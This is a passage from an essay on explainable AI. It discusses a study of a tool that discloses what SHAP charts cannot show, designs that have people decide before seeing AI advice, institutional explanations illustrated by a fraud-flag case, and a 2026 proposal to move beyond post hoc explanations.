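Disclosing the limits helped significantly with unanswerable questions, and the full Navigator helped significantly more. People weren't simply saying "cannot tell" more often, since that would have lowered their scores on answerable questions. With the Navigator, those scores rose for SHAP charts and also for response curves, by 13.4 points. (The paper's overall scores for SHAP charts without help and with the Navigator are four or five points higher than the figures in the table imply, so the separate scores are a safer guide.)

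People rated the explanations about equally easy to understand whether or not they had help, so the ratings again did not show who had understood. But those who learned only about the limits of SHAP charts were less inclined to say the charts were detailed enough. A remedy for ersatz understanding should have this effect, because the charts did leave out what these people wanted to know.

The Navigator has drawbacks. People who used it took about 16 minutes to finish the study, compared with 10 for those who saw only the explanation. Developers also have to write down in advance what each kind of explanation can't show. Xuan and colleagues included common mistakes from their interviews in the Navigator, and the test questions covered similar mistakes, so it might work less well for misreadings nobody anticipated. Even with its help, people got more than a third of the unanswerable questions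 wrong.

The study also tested whether people understood the explanation, not whether the explanation was faithful. Someone could answer all ten questions correctly about a SHAP chart that misrepresents the model, so developers need to test faithfulness separately. Still, questions with a "cannot tell" option make it easy to check whether people are reading too much into an explanation, and a provider could use them to test the staff who oversee its system.

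### Deciding before seeing the advice

A system can also make people think for themselves before they rely on it. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such designs, including one in which people had to decide before they saw the AI's advice. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they saw the advice with an explanation.

Afroogh and colleagues also want systems to ask users questions, such as why a recommendation might be wrong. They cite the finding that when an AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose the design its doctors preferred might therefore reject the most effective one.

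Later evidence is mixed. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, seeing the advice first seemed to make doctors with written explanations depend more on the AI, but the order made little difference in another of their comparisons.

People who decide first also have to do the whole task without help, so the system no longer saves them much time. Deciding first is useful only if their own judgement is reasonably good. Most of the doctors' first diagnoses in that experiment were wrong, so sticking to them would rarely have helped.

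### Explaining the institution

Hatherley and colleagues recommend combining post hoc explanations with what other researchers call "institutional explanations". These describe the choices behind a system, the reasons to trust the company and its engineers, their efforts to avoid bias, and how they worked with the people who would use the system. Hatherley and colleagues would add information about the system's training data, reliability, strengths and weaknesses, and the unusual cases it is known to handle badly.

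Suppose Rosa's agency had published a page saying that it trained its fraud model on five years of claims, that the model wrongly flags one in 50 honest claims, and that the model is less accurate for people who have recently been in hospital. Rosa still wouldn't know why the model had flagged her, but she would have had a reason to mention her four months in hospital.

The agency would have to know about the weakness and be willing to admit it. An organisation that writes its own account can also leave people with a false impression, for instance by describing at length how hard its engineers worked to avoid bias. An error rate for each group is much more informative, and an outside auditor can check it.

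### A proposal to move beyond explainable AI

Afroogh and colleagues think that improving post hoc explanations is like repairing the walls of a house with faulty foundations. Their 2026 proposal would replace them with four things:

- **Interactive AI.** Experts in each field would help to design systems, set standard tests and certify how well each system performs. Audits would track its accuracy afterwards, and other experts could challenge its outputs. Everyone else would rely on these experts, as patients rely on doctors and pharmacists.
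- **AI epistemology.** Researchers would work out when an AI system's output counts as scientific knowledge and not just as a pattern in data.
- **User-sensible AI.** Different groups would get verified outputs through suitable professionals. Specialists in child development, for example, would translate them for children.
- **Model-centred interpretability.** Developers would keep tools such as LIME and SHAP to study and repair models, but would stop presenting the results to users as reasons for decisions.

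For systems in which several AI agents work together and choose their own tools, they also want logs that nobody can secretly alter. A log records what an agent did, which an investigator often has to establish first, but it doesn't explain why the agent did it.

Some evidence supports the emphasis on interaction. Afroogh and colleagues cite a review of 34 explainable AI systems by Robert Hoffman and colleagues, who concluded that systems that adapt through interaction are rare but do the most to help people make sense of them.

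But the proposal depends heavily on experts, who also miss mistakes. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians whose diagnoses became 9.1 percentage points less accurate when they used a biased AI system that came with explanations. They treat this as evidence against explanations, but it is also evidence that professionals often fail to notice when a system is wrong. Experts who test a system on thousands of cases with known answers are more likely to find its faults than a busy clinician who checks one output at a time. Certifying whole systems therefore looks more promising than verifying individual recommendations.

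According to the paper, expert checks could also delay useful systems, introduce a profession's biases, and let powerful interests control who gets approval. They could disadvantage people without access to certified experts.

### Matching the response to the purpose

Someone who contests a decision needs to know what it depended on. A certificate showing the fraud model is accurate wouldn't help Rosa, who knows it was wrong about her. An interpretable model would serve her best. If the agency insists on a black box, it could let her change the facts in her file, such as by filling the gap in her address history, and see the new result. Babic and colleagues suggest something similar for medicine, and compare it to the decision aids that doctors use with parents whose baby may be born extremely early. They cite evidence that people become more willing to accept a model's predictions when they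 can interact with it this way. But people can accept predictions without understanding them, and a fraud model that anyone can experiment with would also be easier to cheat.

A doctor checking whether a single output from a model is right can form her own opinion first, look for warnings about patients like hers, and use any explanation that makes the answer easy to verify. A general account of how the model works helps her less, because even a well-understood model makes mistakes.

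A regulator deciding whether to approve a system should look mainly at trials with the people who will use it, in more than one place. Such trials could have exposed the sepsis models' reliance on hospital routines without anyone having to explain the models. The regulator would need to see new results whenever the developer retrained a model, since the old ones describe the previous version. For decisions about who gets something scarce, the regulator should require rules that people can follow as well as good results.

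Post hoc explanations are most useful to developers who want to improve a system, because they can check each explanation against the model before acting on it.
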